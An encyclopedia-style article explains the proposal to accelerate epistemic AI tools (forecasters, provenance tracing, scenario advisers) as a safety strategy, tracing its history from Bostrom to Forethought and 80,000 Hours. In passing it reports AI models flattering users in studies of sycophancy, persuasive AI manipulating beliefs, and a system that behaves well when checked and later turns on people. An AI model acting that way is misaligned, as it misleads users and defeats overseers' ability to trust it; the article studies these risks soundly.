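# Differential development of epistemic AI as a safety strategy

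## What the proposal says

Differential development of epistemic AI is a proposed strategy for reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Its supporters want to speed up AI tools that help people find out what is true and make good decisions, so that these tools come into use before AI that persuades, manipulates or replaces human judgement does serious damage. The strategy tries to change the order in which particular uses of AI arrive, while leaving the overall pace of AI largely unchanged. In *Project ideas*, the researcher Lukas Finnveden described the aim as raising the chance that people get excellent help from AI in working out what to believe, and reducing the use of AI to persuade them of falsehoods.

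The fullest statement of the proposal is *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It covers epistemic tools, coordination tools such as automated negotiation, and tools aimed at single dangers such as pandemics. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours groups epistemic and coordination tools together as aids to decision making, and the distinction between them is loose. Almost all of this literature consists of arguments and the writers' own estimates, and most of the tools it describes are designs or early prototypes.

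### Three example tools

Epistemic AI means AI systems and tools intended to help people or institutions form accurate beliefs and make better-informed decisions. "Epistemic" means "relating to knowledge and belief", and many authors write "AI for epistemics" instead. The term covers separate products, and Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* also uses it for work that makes general AI systems answer more truthfully. Because the definition depends on a tool's purpose, a tool that misleads its users can still qualify.

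Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness describes a forecasting system that takes ordinary questions, such as how good British AI will be in two years. Nobody could score an answer to that, so the system turns it into several questions with definite outcomes, such as whether a British company will hold a top-ten place in a named ranking by a set date. For each of these, a model specially trained in forecasting looks for similar past cases, searches for recent information (perhaps including the user's private documents) and produces a probability or a range. The user gets the figures, an explanation, and a note on how the precise questions differ from the one they had in mind. Ideally, the system also warns the user when its record on the subject is weak.

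Forethought expects governments, companies and other organisations to use such a system before consumers do, because it may need a lot of computing power and of the user's time. Developers can score forecasts against what happens and train on the results, an advantage few epistemic tools share. Forethought rates current systems as comparable to strong human forecasters, but says their calibration (how well stated probabilities match how often things happen) is inconsistent. It also says they often fail to recognise questions unlike anything in their training, which include some of the most important ones.

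Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) on collective epistemics describes "provenance tracing", in which software traces claims in a news article, scientific paper, social media post or chatbot's answer to their sources. The software splits a document into single claims and marks each as new or borrowed, and as fact or opinion. It follows the citations backwards and makes probabilistic guesses about links that the author left out. Then it scores every link for reliability, deducting points for circular citation and conflicts of interest. The reader sees a tree that runs from the claim down to the original data, or a one-screen summary of why the claim looks sound or contested.

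Ordinary readers may be slow to adopt this. Forethought suggests that the first users are more likely to be developers who need a reliable store of facts for AI models to consult, and people trying to separate robust scientific findings from weak ones. It sees no obvious technical barrier, though errors can accumulate when one model works on another's output, and the system makes the most sense once it covers a lot of material. Following a citation is also more objective than judging how much to trust the source.

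The third tool is an adviser for a high-stakes decision. The nearest of Forethought's designs is the "automated deep briefing", which works like an executive assistant and has the relevant facts ready when a decision comes up. It is one of the personal aids in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) on "angels-on-the-shoulder", presented as a rough research note. A scenario planner from the strategic-awareness sketches better illustrates what a fuller adviser would do. Suppose a minister is weighing a ban on exports of some technology. She describes the situation and the ban to the system. It identifies the main actors and simulates events, with language models choosing each actor's moves and a "game master" model judging the consequences. It repeats the simulation hundreds of times and reports how often each outcome occurred and where a small change would have altered the result. She can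 then ask what happens if she delays or narrows the ban.

Governments and large companies are the natural users. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), also by Finnveden, names governments and the leading AI companies as the actors whose decisions he most wants to be well informed. But there is much less ground truth to check the adviser against than there is for the forecaster. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 before 2030, and a user could easily mistake a coherent scenario for a likely one. Any bias in the game master's judgement also affects every simulated future.

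### What "differential" means

Differential technological development means influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, from 80,000 Hours, gives the example of dangerously capable AI and AI systems that verify compliance with agreements. Two rival developers might both accept limits on risky work if each could be sure that the other was keeping to them. If the verification tools arrive a few months before the dangerous systems, the developers can sign an agreement and check that it is being kept. If the tools arrive a few months after, neither developer has grounds to trust the other, and the dangerous systems get built without the limits. Both technologies arrive in either case, but the order affects whether the limits are in place, so supporters care about gains of months that would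 hardly matter for most inventions.

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) uses the term "differential application development" for speeding up chosen uses of AI without trying to change the underlying technology. For instance, a team could speed up the development of forecasting tools by collecting past forecasting questions, testing existing models on them and building a good interface, without changing the models themselves. Finding a cheaper way to train large models, by contrast, would improve every use of AI, including harmful ones. The appendices distinguish differential application development from attempts to slow risky applications and attempts to favour safer basic designs for AI.

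The separation is imperfect because, as Forethought concedes, one generation's application sometimes becomes the foundation for the next, and automating research in one field may help automate it in others. A negotiation tool, by contrast, is far from the core of AI progress. It might attract some investment to AI and draw some talent away from more central work, and Forethought expects the net effect on the pace of AI to be very small.

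### Terms for the timing argument

The proposal treats the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that can automate almost all economically relevant human work, as a rough deadline for developing epistemic AI tools. 80,000 Hours argues that AI at around this level could compress a century of progress into a decade, so people would have to make decisions in months that once took years. Tools that arrive only afterwards may be too late for the decisions where people needed them most.

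Automated AI research means AI systems doing a large share of the work of building better AI systems. AI could automate other research in the same way, and Forethought expects that anyone willing to use enough computing power could then build strong epistemic tools quickly. Some of what people now build by hand would become easy to reproduce. But dangerous capabilities might advance just as fast, so Forethought advises against waiting until good tools take almost no effort to build.

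Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a project and what would have happened without it. If a charity releases a source-tracing tool in March and a company would have released an equally good one in September, the charity's impact is six extra months of use, plus whatever its example leads others to do. Forethought finds it hard to imagine moving any important application forward by decades. It thinks a project may bring fashionable or obviously profitable applications forward by a few weeks or months, and neglected ones by many months or even years.

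### The claims on which the proposal depends

The case for acting on the proposal breaks down into five claims.

1. **People can tell such tools apart from harmful ones.** Skill at explaining a truth persuasively is close to skill at selling a falsehood. Somebody has to be able to establish which way a given product moves its users. The failure to fear here is epistemic misalignment, in which a tool steers beliefs away from the truth and neither its users nor its makers notice.

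2. **Without a special effort, the tools would come late or be poor.** If ordinary commercial development will deliver good ones before the critical decisions, a safety-motivated project has little to add.

3. **Someone can bring them forward.** A neglected tool may still be out of a small team's reach. There is also the danger of swamping, where better base models or larger commercial efforts soon overtake the project and wipe out its effect.

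4. **The gain outweighs the side effects.** The work might hasten dangerous AI or hand better foresight to people with bad aims. It might also produce trust lock-in, which is lasting reliance on a tool that won trust early without deserving it.

5. **The effort is not better spent elsewhere.** The same people and money could go to technical alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) or to the governance of AI.

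The first four claims must be true for a project to do any good. Whether anyone should choose the project over the alternatives depends on the last claim, which can be false even if the others are true.

Whether each of these claims holds depends on the tool. Near-term forecasts are easy to score, which helps distinguish good systems from bad, but 80,000 Hours points out that financial traders will pay for some of them anyway. Companies have much less commercial reason to build tools for moral and philosophical reasoning, but these tools lack ground truth, and Forethought warns that training an AI on what people find clarifying could easily reward persuasiveness instead. Forethought also doubts that most people would seek out tools for checking what they read. The weak demand that keeps companies from building such tools could leave a charity's version without users too. A convincing case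 for the proposal therefore has to name a tool for which all five claims hold.

### Who accepts which claims

Forethought accepts all five, with modest expectations about how far anyone can shift the timing. It is less sure about side effects, and in its strategic-awareness sketches it calls the overall benefit a best guess that people should revisit. It is bolder about priorities, suggesting that perhaps 30 per cent of people working on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, should already focus on accelerating helpful AI applications. That share is a judgement with no calculation behind it, and it covers coordination and risk-targeted tools as well as epistemic ones.

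80,000 Hours accepts the first four as generalisations, though it expects them to fail for some tools. It disagrees with Forethought about how much effort the work deserves. It ranks the work below its top priorities and would like perhaps a few hundred more people to work on it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because 80,000 Hours says its article draws extensively on Forethought's.

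Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, approaches the question through d/acc, his programme of decentralised, democratic, defensive acceleration of technology. The programme assumes that people can identify protective technologies and speed up their development. His distinctive concern is who ends up controlling them. In a passage quoted by 80,000 Hours, he warns that increasing coordination can do harm when only some groups gain from it. For a d/acc supporter, whether the tools' benefits outweigh their side effects therefore depends heavily on how widely the tools are spread.

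Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on philosophy and AI, is at the pessimistic end of the range of views. He would readily agree that good tools for the hardest questions may come late or be poor, but he also doubts whether anyone can recognise good ones. Forethought links his work on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, to the fear that humanity will make enormous decisions based on mistaken assumptions, such as handing the future to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious.

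One objection is that the market will deliver epistemic tools in time, so people who want to reduce the risks of AI should leave the tools to companies and work on something else. Someone can hold this view and still think the tools are valuable. 80,000 Hours raises the objection without naming anyone who holds it, and grants that it is partly right, because AI companies are already competing to build models that reason well and some decision-making tools will be worth selling.

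## Where the proposal came from

The proposal combines an old idea about the order in which technologies are developed with a newer worry that persuasive AI could harm public reasoning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the older idea in 2002. Several researchers wrote about persuasion and truthfulness in 2020 and 2021, and a programme for building tools has developed since 2024.

### A principle about the order of inventions

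The phrase "differential technological development" comes from Bostrom (2002), in *Existential risks*, a survey of ways humanity might destroy itself or permanently ruin its prospects. One of his main examples was advanced nanotechnology, particularly tiny machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. He thought any ban on them would be broken, because the world has many independent governments and limited surveillance, and someone will probably develop a technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating machines could be fatal.

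People might still be able to influence which technologies come first. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Bostrom also named some technologies that would help against many dangers at once. They included superintelligence, which he thought could advise on policy, as well as intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance. The last three could make people smarter, individually and collectively, and make necessary regulation easier to enforce. So the ambition behind epistemic AI was already there in 2002, though he gave it only a few sentences and didn't say what anyone should build.

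Some items on that list now look odd. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective, and he expects surveillance to increase risk by default. He wonders how much such judgements depend on the danger people are discussing at the time, which was nanotechnology in 2002 and is now AI. He also notes that Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield would have protected the United States but might have made it more willing to strike first. Epistemic AI faces the same difficulty because it relies on Bostrom's principle, which calls for speeding up protective technologies but offers no dependable way to recognise them. Nielsen advises continually re-evaluating each line of work, with independent assessments from varied sources.

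In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two researchers on AI risk, widened the principle to "differential intellectual progress". They wanted research on making AI safe to outpace research on making it more capable. Their version covered ideas and methods as well as devices, so it could include philosophy and better reasoning.

A decade later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, tried to turn Bostrom's principle into advice for governments, philanthropists and companies. Their model was low-emission energy, which reduces the harm from fossil fuels by replacing them, and they proposed a similar approach for synthetic biology and AI. Following the advice requires predicting a technology's effects and influencing how soon it arrives, and they concluded that both are sometimes possible. When they announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum,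 they wrote that the idea had been widely discussed, but only "within a limited community", and that they knew of no earlier academic article that set it out comprehensively. A peer-reviewed version appeared in July 2024 under a new title, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, 2024).

One of the co-authors, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, also wrote a chapter on the principle. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, divides protective technologies into three types:

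- **Safety technologies** modify the dangerous technology itself, as electronic locks do for nuclear weapons.
- **Defensive technologies** reduce the harm without changing the underlying technology. His example is the seat belt.
- **Substitutes** deliver the same benefit at less risk, as solar power does.

Some epistemic tools fit this scheme. Software that flags manipulative arguments is a defence against persuasive AI, and Sandberg counts tools for monitoring compliance as safety technology. An AI adviser for a minister is harder to classify, because it reduces risk only if she asks it a useful question, believes a good answer and acts on it. Sandberg expects the principle to work best where a technology acts directly on the problem and people can judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. He expects it to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable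 and mixed. By those standards, forecasting tools are better candidates than advisers on moral questions.

He also gives a reason to prefer speeding up protective technologies over holding back dangerous ones. Holding back a dangerous technology requires everyone who could build it to abstain, so one mistaken developer is enough to defeat the effort. A protective technology may need only one willing funder, so it can go ahead even if most funders wrongly turn it down.

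### The worry about persuasion

Work on AI and human judgement began separately. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied how machine learning could support reasoning, and this work led to Elicit, an AI research assistant. Supporters of epistemic AI later cited both as early examples.

Other researchers focused on the danger. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that AI built to persuade could damage a society's collective reasoning well before any AI system was able to seize power. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes treated the risk from persuasive AI as somewhat distinct from the risk of AI systems seeking power for themselves. Both wrote before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when few people had held a long conversation with a capable language model, so their essays were forecasts based on little direct evidence.

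*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and co-authors, proposed standards of truthfulness for AI systems and institutions to judge whether particular systems met them. These measures would improve the general systems that most people use, whether or not anyone built a separate tool for checking claims. Finnveden later drew on the paper when he suggested that independent evaluators and auditors should test popular models.

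### From worry to a programme of tools

Three people published versions of the proposal between November 2023 and May 2024. Vitalik Buterin published the first, an essay in which he introduced d/acc and argued for defensive tools that no central authority controls. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, an overview of related ideas, places the essay in the tradition of Bostrom's work and notes that Buterin emphasises speeding up defence more than slowing offence.

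In January 2024, Finnveden published a list of projects that combined these earlier ideas. He cited Ought as a model for research tools, *Truthful AI* on standards, and Barnes and Kokotajlo on the case for regulating persuasion. One of his favourite projects was an organisation that would use AI to investigate important questions and, like the charity evaluator GiveWell, publish its reasoning for others to check. He also suggested a non-partisan government agency to give AI-assisted policy advice. His model was the Congressional Budget Office, which the United States set up in the 1970s so that Congress would rely less on the president's budget staff.

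His other favourite was legislation against harmful persuasion. A law might require a political campaign's chatbot to cite a source for every claim, or to take the same position with every voter. He thought it would plausibly be a good thing if this made the chatbot less engaging. The list therefore covered both parts of Bostrom's principle, promoting helpful uses of AI and restraining harmful ones.

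In May 2024, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, published *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently* (Todd, 2024), which presented the proposal as an opportunity for entrepreneurs. He had come across it on a visit to the San Francisco Bay Area that February, and he credited Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, with suggesting it first. Todd began from the strategic advice that people who think transformative AI may come soon could build something that becomes more useful as AI improves. A company might start by selling forecasts to financial firms, then use the income and credibility to prepare for harder questions. It could also give political leaders a free version, so that they would already be using the tool when a major decision about AI regulation came up.

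Todd's plan accounts for the fact that a good tool is of little use in an emergency if nobody in charge has used it before. The plan also creates a conflict of interest. Todd noted that a project would have to balance its independence against its need for money and access to leading models and decision-makers. The next generation of models might make a product obsolete, and some products might advance AI in dangerous ways. He thought it less risky to find ways of telling when existing models are truthful than to develop new kinds of frontier model optimised for forecasting. He described the post as an invitation to explore and said he had no worked-out proposal.

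In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman argued that even once AI systems could give honest advice, society might need a lot of work on how to trust, verify and test AI advice presented as honest. The influence of honest advice would then have to grow faster than that of AI disinformation and manipulative propaganda. This argument combines the worry about persuasion with Bostrom's concern about the order in which technologies are developed, because the outcome depends on which use of AI spreads first.

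Finnveden returned to the problem of obsolescence in August 2024, in the Forethought essay on what matters in AI for epistemics. He looked for work that more computing power would not make redundant and that companies had little reason to fund heavily. One candidate was software that writes forecasting questions and resolves them automatically, which would produce large amounts of data. Another was experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth when answers are hard to check. He also said he would be very excited to see competent work on getting people to trust reliable AI findings and distrust unreliable ones. He wrote less about this than about technical work, which he attributed to how the essay came about.

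In March 2025 Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Forethought, made epistemic tools part of a wider programme in *AI Tools for Existential Security*. Their appendices relate the programme to Bostrom's principle, restricted to AI and to speeding up development, and to Buterin's defensive acceleration. They still wanted some effort to go into slowing risky developments, but thought this less promising and less neglected. They gave a reason much like Sandberg's, and also argued that slowing a technology sets people against others who are sincerely trying to build it, whereas almost everyone can support a useful application.

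That choice narrowed the strategy. Finnveden's proposed laws were meant to restrain persuasive AI directly, whereas accelerating epistemic tools leaves persuasive AI to develop and depends on people having good tools in time. Whether this approach is sound depends partly on how well the tools work against determined manipulation, which neither Bostrom's principle nor the early essays on persuasion could establish.

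In September 2025, 80,000 Hours published an article introducing the programme as a career path. Zershaaneh, who announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum, said the path included roles for people without a technical background. 80,000 Hours rated the path "sometimes recommended" and warned that the area was not mature and that nobody could be sure which work would be most useful.

Forethought's design sketches, which appeared in 2025 and 2026, described individual products, including the forecasting system and the source-tracing software. Bostrom had named information technology as protective without going into that detail. Once authors began to specify products, they also had to say who would use them first and where errors would occur. These claims are more useful than Bostrom's general one because a prototype can prove them wrong.

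### A small circle of authors

Many of these authors knew and worked with one another. Sandberg and Hobbs were at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded, and Sandbrink and colleagues discussed drafts at meetings there. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the work on AI risk, also funded Sandbrink's doctoral research. Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt both helped write *Truthful AI*. Todd and Finnveden both credit Shulman, and the organisation Todd co-founded later interviewed Shulman and published the 2025 article. A reader who finds the proposal in five places may therefore be reading much the same argument each time. The number of people repeating it is weak evidence that it would survive criticism from outsiders, though this overlap does not make the argument wrong.

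Parts of the proposal have roots beyond Bostrom's work. Deliberately putting defence first is a very old idea, and engineers and officials can see its value without having read him. Sandberg finds perhaps the earliest case in China's Warring States period, when followers of the philosopher Mo Zi spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make aggression impractical. In his clearest modern example, the US National Security Agency, Google and others are developing encryption that can withstand quantum computers before anyone has one able to break today's codes.

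University researchers supplied some of the technical groundwork for epistemic AI. Todd lists Philip Tetlock's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania and Danny Halawi at the University of California, Berkeley, among the existing projects. Their forecasting research tests how well language models and people predict events, which is worth studying regardless of one's views on AI risk. The results help assess whether useful tools are possible, but they do not show that Tetlock or Halawi had arrived at the same strategy.

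Buterin is the closest to an outsider among the main advocates, since he came to the subject from cryptocurrency. But his version, defensive acceleration, is so similar to Bostrom's that it is hard to count as a separate discovery. It has spread further than Bostrom's. According to *Beyond Defensive Technology*, Entrepreneur First, a British organisation that backs start-ups, has built one of its programmes around the idea.

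## The longtermist case: better judgement before the hardest decisions

The main supporters of epistemic AI care most about a few decisions that people may soon have to make and may be unable to reverse. Forethought's examples, in a 2026 article, include how to manage AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, whether to grant AI systems rights, and how to divide up the resources of space. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. On this view, such decisions are enormously important because their effects could last as long as civilisation does. The case also works without longtermism, since an AI takeover would be a disaster for people alive today.

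The three premises of the longtermist case are that most catastrophes from AI would be mistakes, that the quality of people's reasoning when advanced AI arrives would have lasting effects, and that better understanding would help whichever danger turns out to be real.

### Catastrophes that almost nobody wants

In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden borrows the term "unforced error" from tennis, where it means a point that a player loses through her own mistake and not because of pressure from her opponent. He argues that the vast majority of powerful people don't want AI to take over, but many underestimate the chance that it will. For example, a company's directors might release a new model because they think the chance of losing control of it is 1 per cent. If they had known that the evidence supports 20 per cent, they would have waited.

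Finnveden writes that if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk of AI takeover, his probability of a takeover would more than halve. This is one person's judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. No tool could give accurate beliefs to everyone whose beliefs matter. If his starting figure were 20 per cent, well-calibrated beliefs would bring it below 10. A tool that moved people a tenth of the way towards such beliefs might then reduce the risk by about one percentage point, assuming the benefit grew in proportion. The estimate therefore reflects how much he thinks misjudgement contributes to the danger, but is little guide to how much any particular product would reduce it.

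Two countries might both understand the danger of racing to build AI and carry on, because each thinks losing to the other would be about as bad as an AI takeover. Finnveden accepts that such races are another significant source of risk. He expects a government that saw a significant chance of takeover to stop races between its own companies. He is less sure about races between countries, but he is fairly optimistic that they would stop if everyone involved put the chance of takeover at 20 per cent or more. If rivals would keep racing even then, better beliefs would do much less to reduce the risk.

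He makes a similar argument about human extinction. Few powerful people want it, and he strongly suspects that the others could stop those few from causing it. 80,000 Hours applies the idea to human affairs generally, citing wars that all sides later regretted. It thinks most harmful decisions happen because people misunderstand the situation, don't foresee the consequences or fail to find a less damaging solution. The evidence for this is a set of examples and a general impression, and nobody has counted how many disasters fit the description. The last cause is also only partly about knowledge, since two governments can both know that a war would ruin them and still fail to agree on terms.

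Leaders already have human advisers, but Finnveden gives three reasons to expect more from AI. People might become more confident in an AI system's honesty than in most humans', though in some cases this would require a lot of progress in alignment. Cheap AI labour could investigate hard questions thoroughly enough to produce the overwhelming evidence now available only for easier ones. Developers can also control what data a system is trained on. They could train one on data that ends in 2020 and test how often it is right about later events, which they can't do with human experts who already know what happened.

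Asking AI whether AI is dangerous is circular, because anyone who fears that the systems are misaligned has a reason to distrust the answer. Finnveden replies that people may have trustworthy systems at one level of capability while they worry about more capable ones, and that they may be able to rely on AI for questions where they can check a sample of the answers. He grants that a system might behave well on everything people can check and then suddenly turn on them, so his reply does not cover the most dangerous situation.

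### Why the starting point might matter

The argument for starting early depends on path dependence, meaning that early events have lasting effects. Without it, people could wait to fix bad reasoning until AI made that easy. Finnveden's essay for Forethought gives five reasons to expect path dependence. He calls them plausibility arguments and considers them less solid than his case that good reasoning matters.

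People's beliefs are already worse than they need to be, given the evidence and expertise available. Political and self-serving incentives distort them, and better technology won't automatically remove those incentives. This is a good reason to doubt that the problem will solve itself, but it doesn't show that work done now would have lasting effects.

Finnveden's argument about feedback loops gets closer to that. People often choose the truth when the choice is clear, but someone who reasons badly can't easily tell which methods are reliable. She may pick an adviser that flatters her, which makes her worse at choosing the next one. Good reasoning would reinforce itself in the same way.

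Finnveden also thinks people are more willing to trust a method before they know what results it will produce. He calls this the veil of ignorance. Two rival parties might agree to give weight to a forecasting system with a good record on neutral subjects. Once the system predicts that one party's main policy will fail, that party has a motive to deny that the system is reliable. This is probably his strongest argument for acting early, because the opportunity disappears once the system starts producing unwelcome results. People who already distrust similar methods may still reject a new one from the start.

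The remaining grounds concern investment and access. AI companies might steadily improve their systems' forecasting and strategic analysis and share the results with other institutions, or they might use AI almost entirely for technical research. Finnveden can imagine either, and admits that this may only reflect his own ignorance. He doesn't expect companies to neglect these tasks permanently, because sufficiently capable AI should be easy to apply to them, but even a delay could be harmful if leaders made their worst mistakes during it. Who gets access also matters. If governments, opposition parties and AI companies get powerful advice at about the same time, each can check what the others do with it.

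In his earlier list of projects, Finnveden described a more personal kind of lock-in. People will probably use AI assistants to filter what they read, and some may ask to be protected from arguments for views they find abhorrent. If one of those views is correct, they may never find out. Communities could also pressure their members to use such filters.

Forethought also argued in 2026 that AI may weaken two forces that have kept public reasoning from becoming extremely good or extremely bad. The first is that a government needs many willing helpers to deceive its public, and the more it distorts the truth, the more opposition it provokes and the fewer people will help. AI could do the helpers' work. The second is that people in a society that reasons well lose the incentive to watch for new threats to its reasoning. Cheap AI labour could keep watch for them.

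The other force is adaptation. When deception spreads, people lose trust and find new ways to check claims, and when checking improves, deceivers become more sophisticated. Forethought expects AI to change conditions much faster than people adapt, so it thinks it "decently likely" that public reasoning will become much better or much worse than it has ever been.

Forethought sees limits to both improvement and decline. Some things are too complex or uncertain for anyone to predict, and people aren't infinitely suggestible. They can also compare what they hear with the facts or with what people in other countries say, though AI might make both harder. Forethought adds that the loop may be stronger during decline. In its decline scenario, people drift into information bubbles run by AI, their employers pick up the same distorted views, and regulators respond too late. In its improvement scenario,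 people routinely use source-tracing tools, politicians adapt by using subtler language, and most of the gain survives because sources are hard to fake. The improvement depends on a tool that happens to favour defenders, whereas slow institutions are enough for the decline. If so, the argument is a better reason to prevent a collapse than to expect a golden age. Forethought says it has not explored the question deeply.

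### Evidence for the feedback loops

Forethought's historical examples include the Scientific Revolution, in which good methods helped people find better ones, and cults that make members cut off friends and relatives who ask questions. These examples show that habits of reasoning can sustain themselves within a group, but not how often this happens, because all of them are cases where it did.

The best-documented loop involving AI concerns flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models, which endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than humans did. One test used posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The models sided with the user in 51 per cent of the cases where the forum had judged the user wrong.

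Two experiments with 1,604 participants then measured the effect on users. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering version of an AI model. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, even though it had made their judgement worse.

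Cheng and colleagues warn that this preference could reinforce itself if companies train their models on users' ratings and so make them still more flattering. They infer this from the incentives. The experiments measured what people said they would do after a single conversation, and did not follow users over months or observe a company's training. A developer who noticed the problem could also train against it.

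In a different loop, models learn people's opinions from data, repeat them to other people, and then learn from those people again. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop with a mathematical model in which several people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and also consults the AI, which bases its estimate on all of theirs. The people treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, so they count their own opinions twice.

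With N participants in total, including the AI, the group settles on a false answer when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. The left-hand side is the factor by which recycled confidence grows each time it passes from the AI to the people and back. If this factor is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while the confidence people gain from new measurements grows only steadily, so early errors swamp later evidence. With 100 people and one AI, the factor exceeds 1 even if both weights are only slightly above a tenth.

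The result follows from the assumptions, so the question is whether real people and AI systems behave as assumed. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to a source as the group behind it grows, which makes the threshold harder to reach. They also list forces the model leaves out, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion, and say it is an open question how these would interact with the loop.

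They also ran simulations in which a small language model played 100 people consulting a supposed expert that only summarised their own views. In one run, a population that began in two camps ended up with very similar opinions. More usefully, they studied real conversations between users and successive versions of GPT. After some new versions came out, the range of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower. In other cases it grew over time, perhaps because people had learned to use the models for more things. The sudden drops may also have other causes, such as a change in who was using the service. And a narrower range of ideas isn't necessarily less accurate, since people who discover the truth also come to agree.

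Other researchers are similarly cautious about what has already happened. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Epistemic Risks* that feedback loops already make ideas more uniform, but say only that they "may potentially" split society into groups with separate views of reality. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a problem that could emerge, in which AI systems report news that other AI systems absorb and spread until it contaminates the sources everyone relies on. *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in*, in which AI keeps people in false beliefs indefinitely, describes itself as "speculative fiction".

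The evidence on whether people lose the ability to think for themselves is also incomplete. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports both effects in a series of randomised trials, but says there is limited evidence about how they would build up gradually. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026), an overview, concludes that nobody has yet established whether conversational AI causes people to hand over their thinking for long periods.

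The evidence therefore covers only individual links in a feedback loop, mostly over short periods, and all of those links make reasoning worse. The only evidence for an upward loop, in which a good AI tool helps people choose still better ones, is analogy with events such as the Scientific Revolution. Nobody has shown that the quality of the first tools decides where a whole society ends up. That claim is conjecture, but it is reasonable to take it seriously when the possible harm is permanent.

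### Help with many dangers at once

Better judgement would help with many different problems, whereas a stockpile of vaccines helps only if there is a pandemic, and a technique for aligning one kind of AI system may be useless for another. Finnveden wants AI advice about the risk of takeover, the treatment of digital minds, what to do if destructive technology becomes cheap, and agreements between countries to manage an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that each advance speeds up the next. A funder who doesn't know which of these problems will be most serious can still support work that would help with all of them.

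Forethought divides the work of reducing a risk into identifying the challenge and a strategy, coordinating on the strategy, and carrying it out. Epistemic tools help with the first step, which is needed for every risk. In his 2024 essay, Finnveden adds that AI could improve moral deliberation by helping people imagine what a moral principle would lead to in practice, or by showing them when a moral disagreement comes from a factual one.

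He doesn't think making AI better at everything would have the same value. He wants AI to be good at understanding and predicting the world relative to its skill at building new technology, because new technology brings accidents and misuse. He suspects this balance would be safer but isn't confident. He thinks developers can influence it because the two kinds of work differ. Builders usually get quicker feedback and can rely more on precise mathematics, while forecasters and policy analysts have to combine messy evidence from many fields and correct for political bias.

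Supporters less often mention the risk that comes with such broad benefits. If governments used the same adviser for pandemics, arms control and AI, a hidden bias in it would affect their decisions on all three. A failed vaccine leaves other defences in place, but flawed advice may also lead people to neglect those defences. The robustness argument is therefore stronger for several independent tools than for one excellent one, and strongest for tools whose answers people can check.

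### AI advisers that recommend restraint

In 2026 some supporters extended the case by imagining AI systems that simulate the outcomes of different policy choices for decision-makers across society. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion were likely and dangerous, a good AI adviser would notice this and warn against it. If many people had good reason to trust such advisers, they could coordinate around the warning and slow down. Wei Dai has similarly suggested that AI systems with enough strategic competence might realise that they are not good enough at alignment or philosophy to improve themselves safely, and then help people arrange a pause.

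This idea needs AI systems that are strong but not superhuman, and reasonably well aligned. These systems would help keep more dangerous ones from arriving too soon. The idea is appealing because nobody has to solve alignment for the most powerful systems first.

Its supporters acknowledge several ways it could fail. AI companies have a commercial motive to train their systems not to express worries about AI development. An AI adviser might also tell a chief executive what she wants to hear, when she needs it to act more like a doctor, who puts a patient's health above the patient's wishes. Cheng and colleagues' results make such flattery a realistic worry, although they studied personal disputes, not corporate strategy.

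Conflicting advice is another problem. Suppose two rival companies would each slow down if they expected the other to. A warning that both trust could be enough for both to slow down. But if only one company's adviser is cautious, the company with the cautious adviser will expect its rival to press ahead, and may decide it must too. Supporters answer that shared institutions, such as structured debates or public tests of AI systems' reasoning habits, could bring the advisers closer to agreement, though these institutions would have to exist before the decision.

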